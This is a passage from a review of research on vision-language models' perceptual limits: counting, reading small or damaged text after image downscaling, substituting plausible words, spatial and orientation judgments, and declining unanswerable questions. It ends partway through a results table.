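Models may encode the correct count even when they answer wrongly, despite what the five-legged dogs suggest. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this that Pang and colleagues' probe cannot. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues read the total from the activations at a single token, the last in the prompt, just before the model answers. Across four small open models and images of one to nine objects, most kinds of probe recovered the correct count with scores above 80%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes were nearly perfect, although the model itself answered only 67% to 92% of the questions correctly, depending on the image set. The correct count was also readable in earlier layers than the number the model went on to give.

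A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. To test for this, El-Shangiti and colleagues changed the activations of one model, InternVL2-1B, in the direction that the probe associated with the correct count. Accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% on the set that benefited most, while random changes of the same size did not help, so the activations do affect the answer. This method cannot be used to repair a model, because the researchers had to know the correct count to choose the direction. The objects also had a fixed size and a white background, so the probes may have detected the total coloured area rather than the number of objects.

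A readable number need not come from counting objects one by one. People can also sense that there are "about thirty" objects without counting them. *Counting Circuits* (2026) describes the same pattern in models, which are exact for small numbers and noisy for larger ones. Qwen's errors with stones fit this pattern because they spread widely on both sides of the true number. With characters in text, its wrong answers were often off by exactly one, as if it had followed a procedure and made a mistake at the last step.

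Estimation can't explain exact answers for 150 dots. Models can reason in hidden text even when the question asks for a bare number, and Gemini 3.7 Flash used a median of 3,146 hidden tokens per answer at 150 dots. Jia and colleagues read 30 replies in which it reasoned openly about 80 or more dots. In six it tallied the dots row by row, and all six were exact. In the other 24 it divided the picture into regions and added up estimates for each region, and only eight of those replies were exact. So the model can count, but in these replies it usually estimated. Its results also weigh against Pang and colleagues' view that the failure is built into the design of vision-language models, at least when a model can write out its working.

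### Lending the model a finger

A child who loses track while counting can touch each object while saying the numbers. Jia and colleagues let models do something similar. A model could specify a point in the image, and a program drew a numbered tag there and returned the picture. In some versions, the model could also zoom in, grey out objects it had counted or lay a grid over the image. The program did not recognise objects, so the placement of each tag depended on the model's own perception.

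The results on the dots depended partly on how accurately a model could point. Pointing error here means the typical distance between a tag and its object, in thousandths of the image's shorter side.

| Model | Pointing error | Accuracy without tags | Accuracy with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.6 | 100% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.1 | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 8.7 | 48% | 36% |
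| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.7 | 96% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 11.9 | 52% | 38% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.4 | 54% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.9 | 72% | 62% |
| Grok 4.20 | 34.1 | 66% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 48% | 18% |

All four models with an error near 30 or above did worse with tags. Accurate pointing did not guarantee a gain, and only Flash-Lite clearly improved. On photographs of 2 to 10 objects, tags clearly helped only Qwen3-VL-32B, which rose from 65.6% to 78.9%. On crowded photographs, they made no reliable difference to any model. When models listed coordinates without seeing the tags, they did as well as with tags or better in 11 of 15 comparisons.

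Children benefit more from pointing than these models do, although children whose gestures are not yet in time with their number words also benefit less. Children eventually learn to count without pointing, whereas these models retain nothing from one picture to the next. Like children, Flash-Lite skipped objects more often than it double-counted them. In crowded photographs, it missed 38 of every 100 objects and tagged only about four twice. It seldom checked its work, going back to add tags in only 17% of its runs. Its total also depended on the order of counting. When it counted the same dots in reverse, it reached the same total 44% of the time, compared with 65% when it repeated the original order. Reversing the order made almost no difference for Gemini 3.7 Flash (86% and 87%).

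A model could estimate the count first and then place tags to match. To check, Jia and colleagues secretly removed one correct tag before returning the picture to the model. Gemini 3.7 Flash put the tag back in 84% of runs, and its final answer usually matched the number of tags it could see, so the tags were part of how it counted. GPT-5 mini restored the tag in only 33% of runs, and in the ordinary tagging runs its answer often differed from its number of tags. Models were usually right to ignore their tags, since an answer that differed from the model's tag count was closer to the true count 83% of the time.

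## How small can text get before models misread or invent it?

Models read printed text far better than they read clocks or count crowds. But they need enough pixels for each letter, and online services often shrink large images before the model receives them. When too few pixels remain, what the model writes depends heavily on whether the surroundings suggest an answer.

### What shrinking does to a letter

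A letter shrinks in proportion to the picture around it:

height on arrival = original height × (width on arrival / original width)

*Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) lists the image size limits of four services. Recent Claude models receive at most 2,576 pixels on an image's longer side and at most 4,784 visual tokens of 28 by 28 pixels each. These limits shrink a 12-megapixel phone photo from 4,000 pixels wide to 2,212. A capital letter 20 pixels tall in the photo shrinks to 20 × 2,212 / 4,000, or about 11 pixels. In a 7,680-pixel-wide 8K photo, the same letter shrinks to 20 × 2,576 / 7,680, or 6.7 pixels.

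Other services have other rules. Gemini turns any image into a limited number of tokens, 1,120 by default. OpenAI's default setting keeps the image at full size but rejects it if it needs more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. Its "high" setting accepts larger images but shrinks them to 2,500 patches, so a large photo loses more detail on "high" than on the default. Applied to the 20-pixel letter, the rules give these heights on arrival:

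| Service and setting | 12-megapixel photo | 8K photo |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 11 pixels | 6.7 pixels |
| Gemini, default | about 12 pixels | about 7 pixels |
| OpenAI, default | 20 pixels | rejected |
| OpenAI, high | 9 pixels | 5.5 pixels |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open model) | 20 pixels | 14 pixels |

The Gemini figures are estimates. Google doesn't say how many pixels a token covers, so Vohra and Xu inferred it from what Gemini could read. A shrunken photo produces an ordinary answer instead of the error message that a rejected photo would produce.

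### An eye exam for models

Vohra and Xu measured how tall letters must be for models to read them, using a test like an optician's chart. Each image showed a random five-character code in black on a white label, with a thick red ring around the label to make it easy to find. The codes left out look-alikes such as O and 0, and because they were random, models could not use a language prior to guess them. The capitals had ten heights from 4 to 128 pixels, on plain gray canvases from 1,024 to 8,000 pixels wide. With 20 codes for each combination of height and width, most models were tested on 800 images per setting. A reading counted as correct only if all five characters were right. The table gives the "readable size", the height in original pixels at which a model reads half the codes correctly.

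| Model | Setting | 1,024 canvas | 2,048 canvas | 4,096 canvas | 8,000 canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | current limit | 4.7 | 4.8 | 8.1 | 14.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | older limit | 4.4 | 6.8 | 12.5 | 24.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | current limit | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | older limit | 4.3 | 5.5 | 9.9 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | high (as default) | 4.8 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 13.7 |
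| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | ultra high | 4.2 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low | 4.4 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 26.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | medium | 4.3 | 5.2 | 9.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | high (as default) | 4.2 | 4.4 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | ultra high | 4.2 | 4.2 | 5.2 | 10.8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | default | 4 to 6 | 4.2 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6 Luna | high | 4.1 | 5.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |
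| GPT-6.1 Sol | default | 4.3 | 4.5 | 4 to 6 | rejected |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | high | 4.2 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | default | 5.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 | 15.1 |

(Three cells give a range because the OpenAI models also misread some large codes there, so no smooth curve fitted their results.)

Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters of 4.2 pixels on the smallest canvas and 12.0 on the largest. A 12-pixel letter on the largest canvas is shrunk to about 12 × 2,212 / 8,000, or 3.3 pixels, before it reaches Claude. Sonnet therefore needed larger letters because of the shrinking, not because its reading had become worse. The exam had no letters under 4 pixels, so 4.2 may slightly overstate what Sonnet needs.

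Claude's older, stricter limit tests this more directly. It leaves 1.74 times fewer pixels per side on the two largest canvases, so if shrinking were the only cause, the readable size should be 1.74 times as large. The ratio was 1.73 for Haiku and 1.78 for Sonnet on the 8,000-pixel canvas, but only about 1.55 for both on the 4,096-pixel canvas. Qwen's results also suggest a second cause, because its readable size rose from 5.4 to 9.0 pixels across the three smaller canvases, which its host does not shrink.

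Reading half the codes is a low standard for anyone who needs a serial number. Vohra and Xu predict that meeting even this standard on a whole 8K photo requires letters 10 to 13 pixels tall at the default settings that accept such a photo.

### Do models ask for a closer look?

When the letters were less than half the readable size, no model read any code correctly. The models mostly answered that they couldn't read it, though they had been asked directly whether they could. Sonnet and GPT-6.1 Sol expressed high confidence that the code was unreadable in 98% of these cases.

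In one condition, Vohra and Xu told the model to name the region it needed, then sent that region at full detail. The Claude and OpenAI models always named a usable region, and the two Gemini models did so for 87% and 96% of questions. Vohra and Xu did not test whether a model would ask for a closer view without being told to.

An unsure reply is the closest thing to a spontaneous request. Vohra and Xu asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos, and one of the options was that the image did not show enough detail. They looked at the questions that a model got wrong from the whole photo but right from enlarged pieces of it. Haiku chose that option or gave a confidence below 70 in 91% of these cases, and Sonnet did so in 95%. The two Gemini models did so in only 52% and 57%, and answered the rest wrongly with high confidence.

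A program could send enlarged pieces of the image only when Claude replies that it is unsure. This approach came within 1.4 points of the accuracy of always sending them and used 62% to 70% as many image tokens. The saving also shows that Claude didn't reply that it was unsure every time.

Gemini was much more likely to respond that it couldn't read a code. Vohra and Xu attribute this largely to the format, because a random code, unlike a multiple-choice question, never offers a plausible guess.

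### Clean letters and photographed ones

Small text in a photograph may also be blurred, tilted or obscured by glare. For *Hawkeye* (2026), Tang and Shin had people film packaging, books and other household objects with text on them while walking backwards. The transcript of the sharp first frame served as the correct answer for the later, less legible frames. Median text height fell from 28.0 to 10.9 pixels over a clip. The models received images already cropped to the object and had one attempt to read the text, without zooming.

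On these frames, accuracy began to fall when text was around 20 pixels tall. On computer-generated eye charts, most of the same models still read at least 90% of characters correctly at about 5 pixels. Older models needed slightly larger text, 6.3 pixels for GPT-5 and 7.2 for GPT-4o. At 4 pixels, even GPT-6 Astra read only 27% of characters correctly.

So photographed text has to be about four times as tall as clean text. The 20-pixel figure is approximate because Tang and Shin estimated heights in the later frames from the apparent size of the object. It also applies to quick reading, and they report that models do substantially better when given one to seven minutes to reason over the image.

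The two studies together suggest how large text in a big photo should be. If photographed letters must still be 20 pixels tall after shrinking, a capital in an 8K photo has to start at 20 × 7,680 / 2,576, or about 60 pixels, to be safe with Claude. This is only a rough guide, since Tang and Shin did not test Claude. (Anthropic's models declined to copy out the copyrighted book pages in the test.)

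### A gap, a random error or a plausible word

Suppose dirt covers the "t" and "i" in "Beautiful". A reader can leave a gap ("Beau  ful"), make a random error ("Beaurkful") or supply the plausible word ("Beautiful"). Anyone who uses the transcript will see a gap, and a spell-checker will usually catch a random error, but a plausible word shows no sign of being a guess. The guess is right here, but a faded prescription may clearly show the unit of a dose and not how often to take it, and a plausible guess at the frequency could be wrong. In an identity number any digit is plausible, so even a random error looks like a correct reading.

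He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, made the gap the correct answer. Their test, KIE-HVQA, has 400 questions about identity cards, invoices, receipts and prescriptions with artificial blur, stains or low contrast. A model should copy clear characters, include damaged ones that a person could still recognise, and put a space where a character is beyond recognition. The score is the similarity between the answer and the correct string:

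similarity = 1 − (number of character edits / length of the longer string)

Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 35.0%, GPT-4o 30.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 26.6% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 21.5%. On the identity cards alone, Gemini scored 40.5%, GPT-4o 39.3% and Claude 29.3%. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 58.1% after He and colleagues trained it with rewards that included one for leaving unreadable characters blank.

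These low scores are not rates of invention. By the formula, "Beautiful" and "Beaurkful" are both two edits from the correct "Beau  ful", so both score 1 − 2/9, or 78%. Stranger still, GPT-4o scored 22.8% on the clear characters and 36.1% on the unclear ones. A model that read clear text well and invented the rest would show the reverse, so something else, perhaps the answer format, must have cost it points. (The results for two Qwen models of very different sizes are also identical in every column, which looks like a copying mistake.)

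These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer results on damaged documents look better, though they come from a different test. *WeVisDoc* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 70.0 for converting whole pages when they were clean and 72.0 when they had real damage. The score averages separate results for text, formulas and tables, so a few invented words would hardly change it.

Tang and Shin counted blank answers separately from wrong words. Their instructions allowed a model to return nothing if no text was legible. On frames with text of 20 pixels or less, GPT-5 returned nothing 14.5% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 7.4%. In each remaining answer, they counted the words that did not appear in the correct transcript, so the count includes both misreadings and inventions.

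| Model | Wrong words, text above 20 pixels | Wrong words, text of 20 pixels or less |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| o3 | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.9% | 26.5% |

GPT-5's share of wrong words barely rose on small text, probably because it returned nothing for many of the hardest frames. The small Qwen models often produced text anyway. From the back cover of a book, Qwen3-VL-4B produced a passage that began "Story is often a book, appears that misleading our understanding" and then looped on "the story of the story". Hawkeye, a version of the same model that Tang and Shin trained on such frames, matched most of the printed words, and its output began "Every so often a book appears".

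### When the letters are clear but unlikely

Models also supply plausible words when the real ones are fully visible. In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) changed a "MOTEL" sign to "MMOTEL", and models still answered "MOTEL". They then collected 1,730 questions about text with little or no meaning, such as isolated numbers and incomplete words, in photographs of streets, shops and factories. People scored 96.8 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 45.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro 43.2 and the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-3B 48.3. Some of these photographs had faint or partly hidden text, so ordinary misreadings also lowered the scores.

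In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) generated 781 scenes in which a clearly printed but misspelled word matched its surroundings, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. They told 15 models to read the word inside a red box and return only that text, then classified each answer as the printed string, the normal spelling or some other error. They then repeated the test with the word moderately blurred.

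| Model | Correct | Normal spelling | Other error | Normal spelling, blurred | Other error, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 89.8% | 9.0% | 1.3% | 18.4% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.0% | 12.2% | 2.8% | 22.7% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.1% | 19.5% | 2.4% | 40.2% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 62.2% | 19.5% | 18.3% | 26.8% | 20.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 32.3% | 58.5% | 9.2% | 60.5% | 13.3% |

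In nearly nine in ten of its errors on clear text, GPT-5.5 replaced what was printed with the plausible word, spelled normally. Blur doubled its rate of these substitutions but raised its rate of other errors by only one percentage point. Qwen3-VL-8B made these substitutions just as often on clear text but made far more errors of other kinds. GPT-5.5 is the stronger reader, but a user would notice few of its errors and many of Qwen's.

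The surrounding scene is part of the reason models replace an odd spelling with the normal one. When Cheng and colleagues painted everything outside the box gray, Sonnet 4.6's rate of normal spellings fell from 12.2% to 2.6%, although the word itself was unchanged. More reasoning can increase these errors. The "Thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B gave the normal spelling 37.9% of the time, about twice as often as the version in the table. In one case its reasoning included the printed letters "uher", followed by doubts about them and a switch to "usher". The instructions did not allow comments on the odd spelling, and the scenes were designed to mislead, so ordinary signs would produce much lower rates.

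Some models don't correct misspelled words in plain documents at all. Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, scrambled the inner letters of about 7% of the words on pages of English text. Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the original words, while Qwen3.5-4B restored 27% and olmOCR-2-7B, a model made for reading documents, restored 59%. Yet Gemini 3 Flash corrected 11% of Cheng and colleagues' misspellings. The gap could be because scrambling usually moves several letters, or because the pages have no picture, such as a dolphin, to suggest the word.

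The restored word can also be wrong. In an example from *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), DeepSeek-OCR, another document reader, turned "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", into "expected". In the same paper's tests on random strings, which have no underlying word to restore, the model's output was garbled.

### Details that people miss

The strongest models now do better than people on some small details, at least when people can't zoom. For *HumanVQA* (2026), Kang, Wang and colleagues gave 153 people and 20 models the same 960 questions, most with two possible answers, from ten existing tests. People did best when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked, answering 81.0% correctly. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 93.5%, and five other models also beat the human average.

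Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong. For the eleven strongest chat-style models, 76% of these questions came from three tests that use real-world, often very detailed photographs, although those tests supplied only 30% of all questions. On one question about a small object, 13 of 14 chat-style models were right, while at most two of five people were right under any viewing condition.

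This result reflects the display as much as eyesight. People viewed each picture from about arm's length, at a fixed width of 2.5 to 6.7 inches. On a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, even the widest version is about 640 pixels across, so people may have received fewer pixels than the models did. Kang and colleagues measured human accuracy of 60.6% on V*, one of the three detailed tests, while the original researchers reported 98.95%. They suggest that people could not make out the small targets at that size, and they recommend letting people zoom in during future tests.

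## How well do models judge position, direction and depth?

A model can recognise two chairs and read the label on each but still misjudge which one is nearer. How reliably it answers depends heavily on the kind of spatial question.

| Kind of question | Example | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Left and right from a stated viewpoint | Which jar is on the cook's left? | Good from the camera's position, poor from anyone else's |
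| Facing direction | Is the parked car facing toward the camera or away from it? | Unreliable |
| Relative depth | Which chair is closer to the camera? | Good in ordinary photographs |
| Overlap | Is the vase touching the lamp or only standing in front of it? | Poor when something hides the point of contact |
| Following a path | Which socket does this cable lead to? | Improving, but weak when lines run close together or cross |

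### Whose left?

*Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for "the jar on the left". If the speaker is facing the listener, the speaker's left is the listener's right. Judging whether something is in front of a person only requires following their line of sight, but judging whether it is on their left or right requires mentally rotating the scene.

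Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, compared models on questions asked from three kinds of viewpoint.

| Model | Camera | Person or object in the picture | Imagined observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.4% | 55.9% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83.3% | 49.7% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.3% | 48.1% | 45.8% |

When asked what someone else in a scene sees, models often describe the camera's view instead. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 open models, most of them older. In one example, the models saw a card reading "81" with a toy monkey on its far side and were asked what the monkey saw. The expected answer was "18". Across all the cards, 76% of answers repeated the camera's view and only 9% were correct, compared with 25% expected from guessing. However, the card is described as standing upright with the monkey behind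 it, so a real viewer in the monkey's position would see a blank back. Someone across a table would see "18" only if the card lay flat, so the question may explain some of the failures.

Models struggle to judge which way an object faces, even from the camera's position. *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on which way objects face, how they have rotated and how they are turned relative to each other. The best scores were 54.2% on coarse questions, such as whether a car faces toward the camera, and 45.0% on questions about exact angles. On a different set of orientation questions, Xiao and colleagues measured 63.3% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.2% for Claude Sonnet 5.

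### Charts of rotated letters

Opticians use the tumbling-E chart for people who can't read Latin letters. It repeats the letter E with its arms pointing right, left, up or down, so each letter conveys only a direction and has four possible answers. A clock hand, by comparison, can point at any angle.

In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) gave eye charts to Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini through their ordinary chat interfaces. Each chart had 61 letters in rows of decreasing size. The letters all pointed the same way on four charts and in mixed directions on two. The study covers 50,420 readings of single letters, but the researchers did not always log the exact model versions.

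| Model | All directions, Fast mode | All directions, Thinking mode | "Up" chart, Fast mode | "Up" chart, Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 97.0% | 93.3% | 96.6% | 97.5% |
| Grok | 64.1% | 96.6% | 64.3% | 100% |
| Claude | 76.3% | 78.9% | 0.0% | 35.1% |
| Gemini | 43.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

All four models read the chart of right-pointing Es, the letter's normal orientation, with 88% to 100% accuracy. In Fast mode, Gemini correctly read only 11.0% of the letters on the "left" chart and 1.4% on the "down" chart, and most of its errors were to say that the letter pointed right. Thinking mode fixed nearly all of these errors but raised the median time per chart from 8 to 85 seconds. Grok also tended to mistake other directions for right.

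Claude's failure was narrower. In Fast mode it read the "left" and "down" charts almost perfectly but usually called the "up" chart "down". Yet it read 98.7% of the letters on the mixed charts correctly. If those charts included upward letters, Claude can recognise them, at least when the chart also shows other directions.

The wrong answers were also very uniform. When all the letters on a chart pointed the same way, Gemini in Fast mode gave them all the same label in 96% of trials, although its overall accuracy was 43%. Checking whether its answers agreed with each other would have revealed few of its errors.

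Wasif and colleagues also compared the chat interface with an earlier test of Claude through its programming interface. With a prompt that explained how to work out a letter's direction, Claude scored 98.6% through the programming interface and 71.7% in the chat interface's Fast mode. They conclude that a score from one interface may not hold for another. But without the explanation, Claude did better in the chat interface, scoring about 80% according to the study's other figures, compared with 50.1% through the programming interface. The wording of the prompt therefore mattered as much as the interface.

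### Depth, size and overlap

Models are good at judging which of two objects is closer in ordinary photographs. *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) measured accuracy of 98.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 95.7% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95.0% for GPT-5.5. The closer object is usually lower in the picture, and the models made 60% to 82% of their errors on the 15% of photographs where it wasn't.

Comparing sizes at different depths is harder. In one of Dan's computer-generated scenes, a cube 132 pixels wide stands in front of a gap 60 pixels wide. The gap looks narrower because it is farther away and seen at a slant. It is actually 1.85 units wide and the cube is 1.12, so the cube would fit through. All three models answered that it would not.

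On half of the questions about fitting through gaps, the widths in the picture suggested the wrong answer. With reasoning set to low, Opus 5.5 got about 68% of these right, Gemini 50% and GPT-5.5 33%, while guessing would get 50%. More reasoning raised GPT-5.5 to 57%. When Dan gave the models the objects' ground coordinates and exact definitions of the spatial relations, they answered 99% to 100% of all the questions correctly. So the models can do the reasoning but fail to work out the layout from the picture. When they drew the scenes from above, they mostly put the objects in the right order of depth but compressed the distances between them. People also compress these distances, and Dan did not test anyone on these pictures, so it is unclear how easy they are for people.

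Some models also have depth information that they don't use. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) found that the correct depth order could be read from models' internal representations of the objects even when their answers were wrong. Strengthening this signal corrected some of these answers.

Overlap can make it hard to tell whether two objects touch. Objects that overlap in the picture may stand far apart, and a third object may hide the place where two others touch. Opus 5.5 recognised only 10% of these hidden contacts. But the pictures may not have shown enough to settle the question, and the models had to answer "true" or "false", so they couldn't say that the point of contact was hidden.

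### Staying on a line

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to follow a wire and name the coloured dots along it in order. The wires did not cross. Gemini 3 Flash got 76.7% of the sequences completely right, GPT-5.4 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 12.5%. In 40% to 54% of its errors, each model started on the right wire and then jumped to a neighbouring one.

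To test the effect of nearby lines, Hong and colleagues drew spirals of equal length with more or fewer turns. More turns bring neighbouring parts of the line closer together. People's accuracy fell only from 100% on the loosest spirals to 98.6% on the tightest, but GPT-5.4's fell from 94.7% to 20.3%. Reasoning raised its score on the tightest spirals to about 76%. In its written reasoning on these, the model divided the spiral into rings and reasoned about how they were connected, rather than simply following the line.

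Petrova and Chen (2026) found in *TraversalBench* that models followed a line about equally well until it first crossed itself, and much worse after that.

### Questions that people find easy

Three adults tried every question considered for *HumanSightBench* (November 2026). Each had 60 seconds per question and could zoom in, but saw no model answers. A question normally stayed in only if all three independently answered it correctly and none found it ambiguous. *HumanSightBench* also removed questions that could be answered without the image, and then those that models already found easy. Of the 2,876 remaining questions, 172 concern space and 118 visual tracking.

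| Kind of question | Number | GPT-6 Astra | Qwen-3.8 Max | Seed-Evolving | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and change of viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% | 56.5% | 54.6% | 23.1% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7% | 78.1% | 70.3% | 50.0% |
| Following lines | 25 | 84.0% | 80.0% | 68.0% | 28.0% |
| Recognising contours | 61 | 68.9% | 54.1% | 49.2% | 24.6% |
| Visual reasoning in tracking | 32 | 50.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% | 40.6% |

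Removing the questions that models found easy lowers these scores, but counting a question as solved if any of three attempts is correct raises them. One question shows a fox whose head faces the viewer while its eyes look left, and offers five possible directions. Three random guesses would include the right answer 49% of the time (1 − (4/5)³), yet four leading models answered "toward the observer" in all three attempts. If many of the orientation questions have a similar format, 56.5% is a weak result, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 23.1% suggests that it often repeated the same wrong answer across attempts.

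### When the view is not good enough

In some pictures, the best answer is that the question can't be settled. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, tested whether models recognise this. They generated 240 furnished rooms in 3D, so they knew the true size and position of everything, and then placed an object between the camera and a target. They measured how much of the target remained in view:

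visible fraction = target's visible pixels / its visible pixels without the blocking object

Below 5%, they treated the target as hidden. A model could still say whether the target was visible, but the target's position, depth and size could not be determined. For partly hidden targets, they kept only questions that human reviewers could answer. Every question included "Cannot determine" as an option, and they instructed models in the prompt to choose it if the image didn't provide enough evidence.

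Two measures describe how well a model declines. Precision is the share of its "Cannot determine" answers that were appropriate. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it gave that answer. Since 22% of the questions were unanswerable, Gemini 3 Flash's results correspond to these numbers per 1,000 questions:

| | Declined | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unanswerable** | 113 | 107 | 220 |
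| **Answerable** | 70 | 710 | 780 |
| **Total** | 183 | 817 | 1,000 |

Gemini's refusals have a precision of 113/183, or about 62%, and a recall of 113/220, or about 51%. A model that declined at random would have a precision of 22%, so Gemini is better than chance at picking which questions to decline. But it still answered almost half of the questions that had no answer in the picture.

| Model | Answerable questions correct | Precision | Recall |
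|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7% | 41.9% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.3% | 61.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 50.7% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 52.0% | 50.4% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.6% | 45.3% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 52.5% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 62.9% | 8.4% |
| InternVL3-8B | 62.9% | 54.0% | 8.3% |

No model exceeded 55% on both measures. GPT-4o caught the most unanswerable questions, but mainly because it declined to answer so often. The models did well when asked whether the target was visible, so they could often tell that it was hidden but still answered questions about its position or size.

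Zhang and colleagues also moved the camera close to one of two similar objects, such as paintings on a wall, so that their apparent sizes were misleading. Seven of the eight models followed the misleading appearance in 55% to 68% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 35.6% and declined to answer in 38.3%. But 46.8% of the views on which it declined were misleading, compared with 46.6% of all views, so it declined about equally often on clear and misleading views.

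Low recall is less serious here than for hidden objects. Zhang and colleagues caution that a misleading view does not always call for abstention, because the wall or floor may give enough clues to work out the true sizes. They therefore count a refusal as neither right nor wrong in these cases. A model that judges size by the misleading appearance is still wrong, and this also happens with real photographs. For 35 pairs of household objects photographed from two positions, GPT-5-mini contradicted itself on 30, choosing whichever object looked larger in each photograph.

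Models were better at choosing a useful view than at declining to answer from a misleading one. When asked to pick the most informative of five views, GPT-5.4 was right 70.9% of the time. In another task, it was given a misleading view and could either answer from it or decline and then choose a better one. It succeeded only 28.5% of the time, mostly because it seldom declined.

Asking models to check the view before answering made them more cautious in general. GPT-5-mini declined 30.4% of the unanswerable questions about hidden objects, up from 8.4%, but its accuracy on the answerable ones fell from 66.2% to 54.7%. Training on similar scenes made Qwen2.5-VL-7B cautious more selectively. It declined 86.2% of the test questions where the appearance was misleading and got the rest right, while its accuracy on clear views rose from 15.9% to 79.4%.

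A second photograph can let a model answer a question it would otherwise have to decline. On 209 misleading views, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the true size relation 25% of the time. Adding a depth map raised this to 33%, but the model also followed the misleading appearance more often. Adding a view from a better position raised it to 51%.

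## Do models hedge or decline when they misread an image?

Models mostly neither hedge nor decline when they misread an image. On a large exam of questions that people find easy, they expressed doubt in fewer than one in five of their wrong answers and hardly ever declined to answer. It is less clear how useful that occasional doubt is.

### What the developers ask for and disclose

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how it wants its models to behave. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) lists honesty and factuality among the default behaviours the Spec covers. The 2025 version included "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi.

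Model developers also disclose visual weaknesses in their guides for programmers. The current lists in Anthropic's *Vision* guide and OpenAI's guide to image inputs overlap a good deal.

| Weakness | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Approximate, especially for many small objects | Approximate |
| Position | Locations and coordinates are approximate | Trouble with precise positions, such as chess pieces |
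| Small or poor images | Possible errors on low-quality images and those under 200 pixels | Small text should be enlarged |
| Rotation | Possible errors on rotated images | Possible errors on rotated or upside-down text and images |
| Medical scans | Not designed for complex scans such as CTs | Not suitable |
| Other | Can't tell whether an image is AI-generated | Trouble with line styles in graphs, non-Latin text, panoramas and fisheye images |

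Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI mentions analog clocks, or left and right from another person's viewpoint. Anthropic advises users to verify every interpretation of an image, and OpenAI tells programmers to plan for its models' limits. But a general warning doesn't identify which answers to check, and someone who asks a chat assistant to count the chairs in a photograph has probably never read a programmer's guide. An approximate count also looks exact when the model answers only "34".

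### An exam built from known failures

*Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues at Google in November 2026, is the best available evidence on what models do in the answers themselves. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four, and 316 of them come with an image. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

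Kelly and colleagues chose these questions to make models fail. They tried each group's first question four times on five models from early 2026, and kept it only if any model got it wrong at least once. The failure also had to look absurd for such a capable system. They then wrote variations and kept those that at least one of seven models failed. This produced 315 complete groups. The check on human solvers removed 64, and an audit for ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers and similar faults removed another 115.

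Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after this work ended, so the exam isn't tailored to their mistakes. Each model answered every question six times, without tools. The table shows some of the results at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last two columns give the share of groups in which a model would get all four questions right four times each.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct | All 16 correct, vision groups |
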